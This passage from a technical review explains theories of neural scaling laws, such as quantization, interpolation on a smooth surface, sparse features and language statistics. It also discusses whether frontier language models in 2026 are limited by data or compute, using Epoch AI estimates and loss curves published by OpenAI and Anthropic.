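*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives the data exponent for a lookup table that stores the label of every item it has seen and fails on every new one. Item k is missing from U random examples with probability (1 − p_k)^U, so the expected error is the sum of p_k × (1 − p_k)^U over all items. For Zipf data this sum falls as U^(−a/(1+a)), as in the rough count above. With a = 0.5 and 1 million examples, the expected error is 0.94%, close to the 1.05% in the table.

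Other frequency distributions give other curves. If a fixed number of items are all equally common, the error falls exponentially. If there are infinitely many items and their frequencies fall exponentially, the error falls as 1/U. Hutter concluded that power laws are common but mostly have an exponent of 1, much larger than the exponents measured on language. The error of a model with a fixed number of parameters also falls with an exponent of 1 or 1/2 once data is plentiful. Slow improvement therefore suggests that larger datasets keep adding rarer patterns.

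In Hutter's test on the words of a book, the error followed such a power law only for a while, because the book has finitely many distinct words. Hutter called the lookup table "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning and did not know whether the formula a/(1+a) holds beyond it. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), the formula also appears independently in a theory of human debugging, assembly and repair work.

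Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied the idea to neural networks. They called each pattern a quantum, meaning a skill or piece of knowledge that the network either has or lacks. They assumed that a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn a quantum. This assumption leaves the exponents unchanged.

The model was tested on a task made up of 500 subtasks whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with a = 0.4. Each subtask is to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. The predicted exponents are 0.4 for model size and 0.29 for data. Results from networks with 10 to 500 hidden units, trained on 10,000 to 5 million examples, roughly matched these predictions, though the results for model size were noisier. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

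The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. Loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.083 when they left out the largest model, which broke the trend. The frequencies of the quanta should then fall with an exponent of 1.083. To check this, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped together those whose losses depend on the model's parameters in similar ways. The group sizes fell with an exponent of 1.24.

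Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of that figure at 0.2 or more, so *a* could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.44. This range includes both 0.083, which appears to be a slope of the total loss, and the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues obtained after allowing for irreducible loss. Most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of at one, so if quanta exist, most predictions must depend on more than one.

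The relation between the two exponents allows a sharper test. In the 2022 fit, the model-size exponent is 0.34, so the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25, and the fitted value is 0.28. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the model-size exponent is 0.35, so the theory predicts 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37 with a standard error of 0.02. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a similar mismatch for training steps, where the quantization model usually predicts too small an exponent. A rival that the paper calls the Domino model predicts equal exponents for model size and steps. This fits published results better but also fails in some cases.

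### Interpolation on a smooth surface

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, derived power laws from geometry, without assuming separate patterns. An image has thousands of coordinates, but a network may represent images as points on a surface with far fewer dimensions, d. The trained network interpolates between its training examples on this surface. With U examples, the typical distance from a new input to the nearest example shrinks as U^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many examples. If the network's fit is piecewise linear, its error grows as the square of this distance and a squared-error loss as the fourth power. The reducible loss then falls as

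U^(−4/d)

The same argument works for parameters if a network with N parameters divides the surface into about N regions, and the exponent is again 4/d. By this formula, an exponent of 0.28 would correspond to a surface of about 14 dimensions.

This exponent applies when the other resource is effectively infinite. Bahri and colleagues call the loss resolution-limited in that case, because the scarce resource determines how finely the network can divide the surface. In the variance-limited case, the resource that grows is already abundant and the other one stays fixed. The loss approaches a plateau, and the gap to the plateau shrinks as 1/U or as 1/width, whatever the data. (The width of a deep network grows roughly as the square root of N.)

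The exponent of 1 comes from random sampling. The training loss, averaged over U random examples, fluctuates around the average over all possible examples with a variance proportional to 1/U. If the trained network depends smoothly on its training loss, its expected test loss shifts by an amount of order 1/U.

| Run, trained to convergence | Effect of more distinct data | Effect of a wider model |
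|---|---|---|
| Large model, scarce data | Resolution-limited: exponent depends on the data | Variance-limited: exponent 1 |
| Small model, ample data | Variance-limited: exponent 1 | Resolution-limited: exponent depends on the data |

Bahri and colleagues tested each case separately. They measured the variance-limited effect of data by training networks of about 1,000 parameters on far more than 1,000 examples and averaging over many random subsets. They measured the variance-limited effect of width by training very wide networks on about 100 examples and subtracting the loss of an infinitely wide network. Both exponents were close to 1 across several architectures, datasets and loss functions.

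For the resolution-limited cells, a fixed "teacher" network labeled artificial inputs whose dimension could be chosen. The measured exponents closely matched 4/d. The relation was less clear on standard image datasets. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, merging the classes into broader ones left the exponent unchanged. Adding noise to the photographs in the related CIFAR-10 dataset changed it strongly. The exponent thus seems to depend more on the inputs than on the labels the network has to predict.

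The terms "resolution-limited" and "variance-limited" describe how the loss responds to a single resource, so both can apply to the same run. They do not correspond to "data-limited" and "compute-limited". A data-limited run is resolution-limited in data and variance-limited in width, as the first row of the table shows. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) makes the same point for linear models, where the bottleneck resource always has the resolution-limited exponent and the others have variance-limited exponents. Neither term covers a shortage of compute, because the theory assumes training has converged.

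The variance-limited exponent supports the principle, which Kaplan and colleagues called speculative, that the increase in loss from finite data shrinks as 1/U when data is plentiful. It conflicts with the additive law of 2022, in which the data term falls as D^−β however small the model is. The overtrained models of Gadre and colleagues showed no sign of the steeper fall. If the data term of their run at 640 tokens per parameter had fallen as 1/D from 20 tokens per parameter onwards, its loss would have been about 0.17 nats (8%) lower by the 2022 constants. The additive law's error was only 0.7%. However, these single-pass runs may have been far from convergence, so the theory may not apply to them.

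*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counts at least three different explanations of resolution-limited scaling, which can be compatible. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a model with both quanta and smooth surfaces as special cases. In one of its regimes, the slower of the two mechanisms sets the exponent. The exponent is then the smaller of a and c/d for model size, and the smaller of a/(1+a) and c/d for data, where c is a constant. If c/d lies well between a/(1+a) and a, rare patterns determine the data exponent and the geometry of the surface determines the model-size exponent.

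### Dense and sparse features

The geometric theory gives the same exponent for data and model size, while the pattern theory gives a smaller exponent for data than for model size. Random-feature models, which are simple enough to solve exactly, show where the difference comes from. Each input has a very large number of underlying features, but the model receives only N fixed random mixtures of them and learns one weight for each mixture.

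Maloney, Roberts and Sully analysed the case in which every feature is present in every example and the variance of feature j falls as j^−(1+a). As Sous and Winer (2026), in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, summarise their result, the loss is proportional to

(1/N + 1/U)^a

A model with N parameters trained on U examples can determine at most about min(N, U) features. The loss exponents for N and U are therefore both a, the limit changes from one to the other where N and U are about equal, and the best N and D both grow as C^0.5.

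Sous and Winer then made the features sparse. Feature j is non-zero in an example only with probability j^−(1+s), and its squared size when present is j^−(1+t). The number of features that appear at least once in U examples grows only as U^(1/(1+s)). A feature that never appears leaves its weight unknown, however many parameters the model has. For s above zero, the loss becomes approximately

N^−(s+t+1) + U^(−(s+t+1)/(s+1))

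and the switch comes at N ∝ U^(1/(1+s)). If all features have the same size when present (t = −1), the exponents are s and s/(1+s), exactly those of the pattern theory. The exponents therefore differ when each example contains only a few features, and they are equal when every example carries information about all of them.

The experiments used s = 1 and t = 0.3, which gives exponents of 2.3 for N and 1.15 for U. About 1.77 × √U features appear in the data, or 177 in 10,000 examples. A model with 1,000 parameters trained on 10,000 examples is thus limited by data, even though it has ten times as many examples as parameters, so comparing N with U directly would misidentify the limit.

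The difference was smaller in a network with a non-linear hidden layer and fixed random first-layer weights. With sparse features, the exponent was about 1.5 for model size and 1.2 for data, while with dense features 1.5 fitted both. Sous and Winer also caution that training for only a few passes may hide the effect of sparsity.

### Collapse onto one curve

In these experiments, Sous and Winer used a test that could be useful for language models. They multiplied each measured loss by N^2.3 and plotted it against √U / N. Runs with many different combinations of N and U fell on a single curve. On the right, where data is plentiful for the model's size, the curve is flat because the loss depends on N alone. On the left, it slopes because data is the limit. A run's position on the horizontal axis therefore identifies its limiting resource, regardless of the run's absolute size.

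The curve has a sharp peak between its two ends, at about 0.56, where the number of parameters equals the number of features in the data. This is double descent, which also appeared in the repeated-text runs of Muennighoff and colleagues. Early stopping or stronger safeguards against overfitting smooth the peak.

The 2022 law for language models implies a collapse too. Multiplying the reducible loss by N^α gives

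(L − E) × N^α = A + B × N^α / D^β

The right-hand side depends on N and D only through D^β / N^α, so a collapse alone does not show whether the two terms add or only the larger one counts. These cases can be distinguished by the height of the curve where the two terms are equal. There, the additive law gives twice the reducible loss of a law that takes the maximum. The test also needs an accurate value of E, because subtracting the wrong value spreads the curves apart.

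Kaplan and colleagues' results for language models already pass one test of this kind, because the overfitting penalty fell on one curve when they plotted it against N^0.74 / U. But the exponent of 0.74 fits neither the basic pattern theory, in which data must grow faster than the model, as N^(1+a), nor the dense random-feature model, in which data must grow in proportion to N.

### Limited training time

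Patterns also take time to learn, even when the dataset contains them and the model has enough capacity. Michaud and colleagues assumed that the number of steps needed to learn a pattern is proportional to 1/p_k. The loss then falls with the number of steps S as S^(−a/(1+a)), the same exponent as for distinct data. If this is right, the exponent of a single-pass curve does not help distinguish a shortage of steps from a shortage of text.

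*Effective Frontiers* makes the assumption more general. In its model, the share of pattern k that remains unlearned after S steps is about

exp(−c × S × p_k^b)

where c and b are constants. The network has learned a pattern once S × p_k^b is well above one, so the loss falls as S^(−a/(b(1+a))). Setting b to 1 gives the result of Michaud and colleagues. A larger b means that each appearance of a common pattern also teaches the network more than each appearance of a rare one. Calculations for networks without non-linear units put b at 2 or more, and an experiment on artificial data with 1,000 distinct tokens gave 2.03.

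The exponent for compute depends on how the developer uses the extra compute and on which limit is active. The table gives its value for a = 0.5, assuming capacity is proportional to N and compute to N × S.

| Use of extra compute | Limit | Exponent if b = 1 | Exponent if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More steps for a fixed model, ample text | Training time | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Best mix of larger models and more steps, ample text | Model size and training time together | 0.20 | 0.125 |
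| More steps on text whose patterns the model has already learned | Distinct data | 0 | 0 |

The first row has the largest exponent, but that exponent holds only until the model reaches its capacity. The second row describes the compute-optimal frontier, which connects the best points of many curves of the first kind, so it is shallower than each of them.

Effective Frontiers uses this framework to explain why the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 disagree. Under this explanation, the 2020 law balances model size against training time, and the 2022 law balances it against data. The paper's measurements do not support its explanation of the 2020 law. For the best model size to grow as C^0.73, the exponent for training time would have to be 2.7 times the exponent for model size. In the experiment on artificial data, where capacity grew only as N^0.53, the ratio was about 0.6, which gives C^0.38.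 The errors in counting and warmup that Porian and colleagues identified better explain the disagreement.

The groups of Bordelon and Paquette have derived the effect of training time in random-feature models. According to Sous and Winer, these single-pass analyses can also yield a best N and D that grow as C^0.5. Such models can pass through several phases with different exponents (the title of Paquette's paper includes "4+3 phases"). Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, point out that some of these results contradict the additive formula of 2022.

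### Exponents predicted from the statistics of language

The theories above contain constants, such as a or d, that are hard to measure in real text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, replaced them with two that can be measured. The calculation is for the data-limited case, where model size and compute are ample:

1. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them. Its strength falls as n^−c.
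2. In a dataset of U tokens, random noise in such a link is of order U^−0.5. A model can detect links only up to the distance where n^−c equals the noise, so the longest usable context grows as U^(1/(2c)).
3. The uncertainty about the next token falls towards its minimum as n^−h when the model can use n previous tokens.
4. Combining these, the reducible loss falls as U^(−h/(2c)).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured c from counts of token pairs and h from the losses of trained models at different context lengths. They then compared the predicted exponent with learning curves.

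| Text | h | c | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, doubling the text thus extends the usable context by 48% and lowers the reducible loss by 12%. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within their confidence intervals, over up to 10 of the first 12 dataset sizes for TinyStories and all 8 for WikiText. When Cagnetta and colleagues multiplied the loss at context length n by n^h and plotted it against U / n^(2c), the curves for all n also fell close together.

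The derivation assumes that a network quickly learns to use the context within its reach, so the length of that context limits its performance. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the remaining loss did fall faster than the overall scaling law. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks, which would then have smaller exponents.

The agreement is impressive for a formula with no constants fitted to the learning curves, but the evidence has some weak points. Because h comes from trained models, the prediction is not fully independent of training, although several architectures gave similar values. In WikiText, the correlation between tokens follows one power law up to distances of about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and the prediction uses only the first. For one type of model on TinyStories, the collapse looked sharper with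 c between 0.6 and 0.7 than with the measured value of 0.88.

The collapse formula also treats the irreducible loss as negligible. Its predicted exponents are therefore closer to slopes of the total loss, which flatten at larger scale, than to Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.28 or the 0.23 to 0.24 that Kim and colleagues found in data-limited runs.

The theory also predicts another switch, when the usable context reaches the length of the model's context window. The window then becomes the limit, and more text no longer helps by lengthening the usable context. In the experiments the usable context was a few tens of tokens. If the TinyStories exponent held, 10,000 times as much text would extend it about 190-fold, to several thousand tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues have not tested whether the law holds for trillions of tokens of text and windows of 100,000 tokens or more.

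### Power laws without power-law data

Most of these theories trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues showed that the loss can follow a power law even when the data does not. They trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of 8,192 points with about 53,000 randomly placed connections. All points have roughly the same number of connections, so neither the points nor the steps between them have power-law frequencies. The reducible loss still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. For the curves of loss against dataset size, the squared error of a power-law fit was about one twenty-fourth that of an exponential fit.

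These exponents are much larger than those for language. A learner that just counted the steps between points would have a data exponent of 1, for the same reason as in the variance-limited regime. Hutter also found that many kinds of data give exponents near 1. The experiment therefore shows that a power law alone is poor evidence for Zipf-distributed patterns, but it does not explain why improvement on language is so slow.

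Barkeshli and colleagues approached that question by training two-layer transformers on progressively simpler text: first web text, then text generated by smaller and smaller language models, and finally text in which each token depends only on the one before it. As the text became simpler, the exponent for model size changed steadily, while the one for data stayed near 0.5. They also found that fitting each curve separately, with its own floor and exponent, was more accurate than using the additive formula. If the exponents do depend on the amount at which the other resource is fixed, no single pair of exponents describes the switch between the two limits.

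Data can also produce learning curves that are not power laws. In the Random Hierarchy Model, which generates examples from several levels of hidden rules, the error follows an S-shaped curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) reports that the amount of data needed for the error to drop grows exponentially with the number of levels.

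Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) warn in their review, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, that exponents are not necessarily universal properties of the data. They can also depend on how developers process the data and on whether the network learns new internal features during training or keeps those it started with. Consistent with this, Ardalani and colleagues found different exponents after filtering the same web text in different ways.

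### Predictions about the switch

The theories disagree most clearly about how fast data must grow with model size. In the table, capacity grows as N^g, where N is the number of parameters.

| Theory | Exponent for N | Exponent for U | Boundary between model limit and data limit | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate patterns (Hutter; Michaud and colleagues) | a | a/(1+a) | U ∝ N^(1+a) | Artificial tasks; indirectly on Pythia |
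| Smooth surface (Bahri and colleagues) | 4/d | 4/d | U ∝ N | Artificial data and small image datasets |
| Sparse features (Sous and Winer) | s+t+1 | (s+t+1)/(1+s) | U ∝ N^(1+s) | Artificial data |
| *Effective Frontiers* | ga | a/(1+a) | U ∝ N^(g(1+a)) | Artificial data |
| Language statistics (Cagnetta and colleagues) | none given | h/(2c) | none given | Small transformers on two collections of text |

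Measurements on language disagree too much to settle the matter. In the rule of Kaplan and colleagues, distinct data grows as N^0.74, while the word-level experiments of Hestness and colleagues imply N^1.45. For tokens processed in a single pass, the 2022 fit gives N^1.2 and the refit gives N^0.95. Only Effective Frontiers can accommodate all four exponents, because g is free to vary. The values from its own experiment (g = 0.53 and a = 0.5) give an exponent of 0.8. Leaving g free also makes the theory hard to refute unless someone measures g and a separately in a language model.

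The theories of training time also predict how many passes over a text are useful. The limit switches from training time to distinct data when S is proportional to U^b, so the useful number of passes grows as U^(b−1). This number is the same for every dataset if b is 1, as in the effective-token law of Muennighoff and colleagues, and grows in proportion to the dataset if b is 2. Qin and colleagues instead found that the value of repetition falls as U^−0.42, a decline that none of the theories explains, though short runs dominated by warmup may have exaggerated it.

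None of these papers tests its predicted switch on a large language model. Such a test would require runs that vary model size, distinct tokens and training steps separately, as Qin and colleagues did for models of up to 600 million parameters. If the rescaled losses collapsed onto one curve, its horizontal variable would give the boundary, and its shape would show how abrupt the switch is. Testing the variance-limited prediction would require training a small model to convergence on increasing amounts of text, to see whether the gap between its loss and its floor eventually shrinks as 1/U. The language-statistics theory is the easiest to extend, because anyone can measure c on a new corpus before training on it and estimate h with a modest series of models.

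## Which resource limits frontier language models in 2026

To identify the limiting resource, an outsider needs a model's parameter count, its training compute, the number of tokens it processed and the amount of distinct text those tokens came from. Developers of the most capable models publish almost none of these figures. An outsider can still estimate how much text a large training run needs, compare that with how much text exists, and check the result against the few measurements companies have released.

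### Tokens needed for large runs

Training compute is about 6ND. If M is the number of tokens per parameter, then N = D/M, and a budget C pays for

D = √(M × C / 6)

tokens. At the usual compute-optimal ratio of 20, a run of 10^27 FLOP calls for 2.9 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens. The table gives other budgets and ratios.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters at M = 20 | Tokens at M = 20 | Tokens at M = 100 | Tokens at M = 2,000 |
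|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion | 41 trillion | 180 trillion |
| 5 × 10^26 (about Grok 4) | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion | 91 trillion | 410 trillion |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 130 trillion | 580 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 | 20 trillion | 410 trillion | 910 trillion | 4,100 trillion |

At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, training tokens grow with the square root of compute, so 100 times the compute needs only 10 times the tokens. Raising the ratio 100-fold at the same compute also takes 10 times the tokens.

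### The stock of public text

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the effective stock of public text written by people at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too low in quality for training and allows for several passes over the rest. Epoch AI estimates that repetition enlarges the stock by a factor of two to five, which implies roughly 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens. The 300 trillion figure is therefore an upper limit on D, the number of useful tokens processed, and overstates U, the number of distinct tokens.

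The benefit of repeating text is uncertain at this scale. For a model with 3 trillion parameters, the formula of Qin and colleagues predicts that unlimited repetition would help only as much as adding about 12% more new text, but this estimate extrapolates to 5,000 times the size of their largest model.

At 20 tokens per parameter, a single training run on 300 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. The ends of the interval for the amount of text correspond to 3 × 10^27 and 3 × 10^29 FLOP, so a tenfold uncertainty about text becomes a hundredfold uncertainty about compute. Epoch AI estimated that the largest compute-optimal run the text could support was 5 × 10^28 FLOP, and it expected developers to reach that level in 2028. Its 80% interval for when the text would be fully used ran from 2026 to 2032.

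Forecasts of when text will run out have changed before. In 2022, Epoch AI predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. Later research showed that carefully filtered web pages can train models better than curated collections, which made the estimate of good text five times larger, and that models can be trained on the same text several times without much harm. In August 2026, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) still cited Epoch AI's range for the view that public text could run out within six years. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI named scarce pretraining text as a possible obstacle but still expected that training compute would probably return to its earlier growth.

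### How model design moves the date

The date when a training run would use 300 trillion tokens depends on how many tokens developers give each parameter. Epoch AI measures overtraining as a multiple of the compute-optimal ratio. By this measure, Llama 3 70B, with about 210 tokens per parameter, is overtrained by a factor of about 10. The next table shows how much compute a run needs to use 300 trillion tokens under different designs, along with the dates Epoch AI projected in 2024, where it gave them.

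| Design | Tokens per active parameter | Compute that uses 300 trillion tokens (FLOP) | Epoch AI's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, compute-optimal | 20 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 2028 |
| Overtrained 5 times | 100 | 5.4 × 10^27 | 2027 |
| Overtrained 10 times | 200 | 2.7 × 10^27 | none given |
| Sparse, 20 tokens per total parameter | 625 | 8.6 × 10^26 | none given |
| Overtrained 100 times | 2,000 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2025 |

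The sparse row describes a mixture-of-experts model with the proportions of Kimi K2, which has 31 times as many total parameters as active ones. Sparsity makes the date earlier if the optimal number of tokens scales with total parameters, because training with the same compute then requires more text, but it doesn't affect the date if the optimal number scales with active parameters.

Developers can also delay running out of text by training larger models on the same text. Epoch AI calls this undertraining and calculates that it could deliver the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before the gains level off.

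The date in the last row of the table has passed, but nobody outside the companies can say whether text has already run short. The open models described earlier processed 15 to 45 trillion tokens, well short of 300 trillion. But Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that frontier models are overtrained by up to 100 times. At that ratio, a run of 10^26 FLOP would train about 90 billion active parameters on 180 trillion tokens, more than the implied stock of distinct text. At the ordinary ratio of tokens to parameters, the same compute would need only 18 trillion tokens.

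### Evidence for a data limit

Demand for text grows much faster than supply. If training compute grows fourfold a year and web text grows 3%, then at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the tokens needed for the largest run double every year, while the stock of text takes about 23 years to double. Demand would eventually exceed supply even if these rates were somewhat different, but growth rates alone are little evidence of whether it already has.

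DePue argues in *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026) that the field is now leaving the compute-limited regime, because only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text exist and the internet adds too little good text each year. That figure matches Epoch AI's estimate, which already counts repeated passes over the same text. DePue also argues that the available text covers some fields poorly. Models do worst in fields where text is private, expensive or unwritten, and more compute can't supply a procedure that nobody has written down. DePue expects that models would handle accounting or legal advice as well as programming if developers had equally good data for those fields.

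The argument about coverage is stronger because it does not depend on the total stock of text. A model can be short of accounting data while trillions of tokens of other text remain unused, just as Sedova and colleagues' mixtures were data-limited in German and compute-limited in English. However, this also means that "data-limited" in DePue's essay covers several shortages with different remedies, and evidence of one shortage is not evidence of the others.

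Chinese text is scarce in the same way. According to Stan, Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English. If the same share applied to tokens, Epoch AI's stock would include about 4 trillion tokens of Chinese. Large platforms such as WeChat and Douyin do not share their data with outside developers. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028, in fields from manufacturing to healthcare. Models can learn much from other languages, so the shortage limits their knowledge of Chinese sources more than their general ability.

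Spending roughly indicates which input developers find scarce. DePue estimates that the whole industry pays data vendors about $7 billion a year, excluding the companies' in-house data efforts, and expects data spending to pass $100 billion a year by 2030. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $9 billion on research compute in 2025. Compute therefore still took the larger share, though the comparison understates the role of public text, which costs little to collect until the supply runs out.

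### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

The main evidence against a hard data limit comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published pretraining results for the company's models back to GPT-3.5. The measure is log-perplexity (the cross-entropy loss) on held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. Pachocki wants developers to use it as a shared measure of progress and a basis for common safety limits.

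METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the 13 results. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to loss against release date, excluding an unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and METR's range is 4 to 10, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

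The table shows some of the losses next to scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The losses for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other figures come from 机器之心.

| OpenAI model | Loss on held-out code | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | not given |
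| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | not given |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | unknown |

Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own curve, in Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). On Anthropic's test text, the loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models up to February 2025, and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model that Anthropic had released. An unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.225. On average, the loss fell by about 0.018 a year until February 2025 and by about 0.031 a year from then until the unreleased model. This is a milder change than OpenAI's, although averages over such long periods would smooth out a sharp break in early 2026. The two companies use different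 test text, so their loss levels can't be compared.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using it alone as a limit. One reason is that o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o in the table but a far higher capability score. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that pretraining loss does not measure.

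According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them far less, and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the totals include reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply there that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could exceed the figure, since the statement covers only "most" models.

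### What a falling loss can show

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's loss curve as confirmation that pretraining still improves models. The curve supports that much, because the loss could not have fallen from 0.91 to 0.76 if text, compute and methods had all stopped helping.

More compute, more text, better-chosen text and better training methods all lower the loss, so a falling curve does not identify which resource caused the fall. A data-limited developer can also produce a falling curve by improving the training method, because each better method has a lower asymptote on the same text. Since the test text is code, a larger share of code in the training mixture could also lower the loss without any increase in total text or compute.

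Even the size of the improvement is uncertain, because nobody knows the irreducible loss on this code. Borrowing the 2022 exponent of 0.154 for reducible loss against compute, the fall from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra is worth the following:

| Assumed irreducible loss | Reducible loss, GPT-4 | Reducible loss, GPT-6.2 Astra | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 6 times |
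| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 19 times |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 250 times |

Ordinary growth in training budgets could explain the first row. The last row would require large gains from methods or text as well.

The flat loss before 2026 is equally ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Running out of text could explain this, but so could limited growth in pretraining compute. Epoch AI reported in September 2025 that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute. Companies were putting their extra compute into later training stages, so pretraining had little chance to improve.

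The way loss was measured may also make the curve look flatter than it is. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures do not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by 5%, or about 0.045, which would hide two years of progress at the earlier pace. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using little held-out data.

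gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then trained progressively larger models with compute that it had not been able to use before. On this account neither text nor compute was the limit before 2026. The obstacle was engineering, and the steep fall is partly a catch-up that will end. The account relies on public remarks and outside estimates, but it fits the timing, and a forecast that extends the steep line should first rule it out.

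The compute disclosure helps narrow down what limits Anthropic. If its frontier models stayed below 10^26 FLOP while the loss kept falling, most of the gain must have come from changes in methods or text rather than from larger single runs. This doesn't necessarily mean the company is data-limited. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, generated data and reinforcement learning all use it. The company may also be deliberately overtraining its models, which would make them model-limited.

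Cotra and Denain discuss what further data would help interpret the acceleration, and Raschka asks for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would separate the effect of growth in compute from everything else. To separate the effect of text from that of methods, companies would also have to publish each model's active and total parameters, tokens processed and distinct tokens. The most direct evidence would come from two training runs with the same method and compute, one on the full corpus and one on half of it with twice as many passes. If the losses were equal, distinct text would not yet be the limit.

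Companies are reluctant to release such figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

### Better text compared with better models

Patel and Han measured the contributions of text and model design separately, at a small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public text collection. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, to the far larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. They then trained combinations of recipes and collections with up to 10^19 FLOP.

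The training texts differed, which made losses incomparable, so the comparison used average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and six years of better models reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the two reductions in compute multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or a factor of 1.9 a year.

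The result is weak evidence of a data limit, although it shows that text quality matters. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP processes about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText, the older collection, contains. That collection had not run out, so the saving came from better text, not more text. Selection can keep improving without new text, but only while the existing stock still contains good text that earlier filters missed.

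Patel and Han give several reasons why the ratio may differ for frontier models. Small models have little capacity, so poor text hurts them more. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large run would have to repeat dozens of times. Many improvements in model design make very large runs possible, a benefit that a comparison at 10^19 FLOP cannot capture. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example: a mixture-of-experts design might save 10% at 10^20 FLOP but be four times as efficient at 10^25. The experiments left out text generated by other models. Patel and Han call its value a crucial open question, since progress in pretraining would stall if generated text cannot extend a fixed stock of text.

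### Tasks and graders for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the optimizer makes the better attempts more likely. This stage needs tasks, reliable graders and compute for the attempts. The stock of human writing does not limit it directly, because the training text comes from the model.

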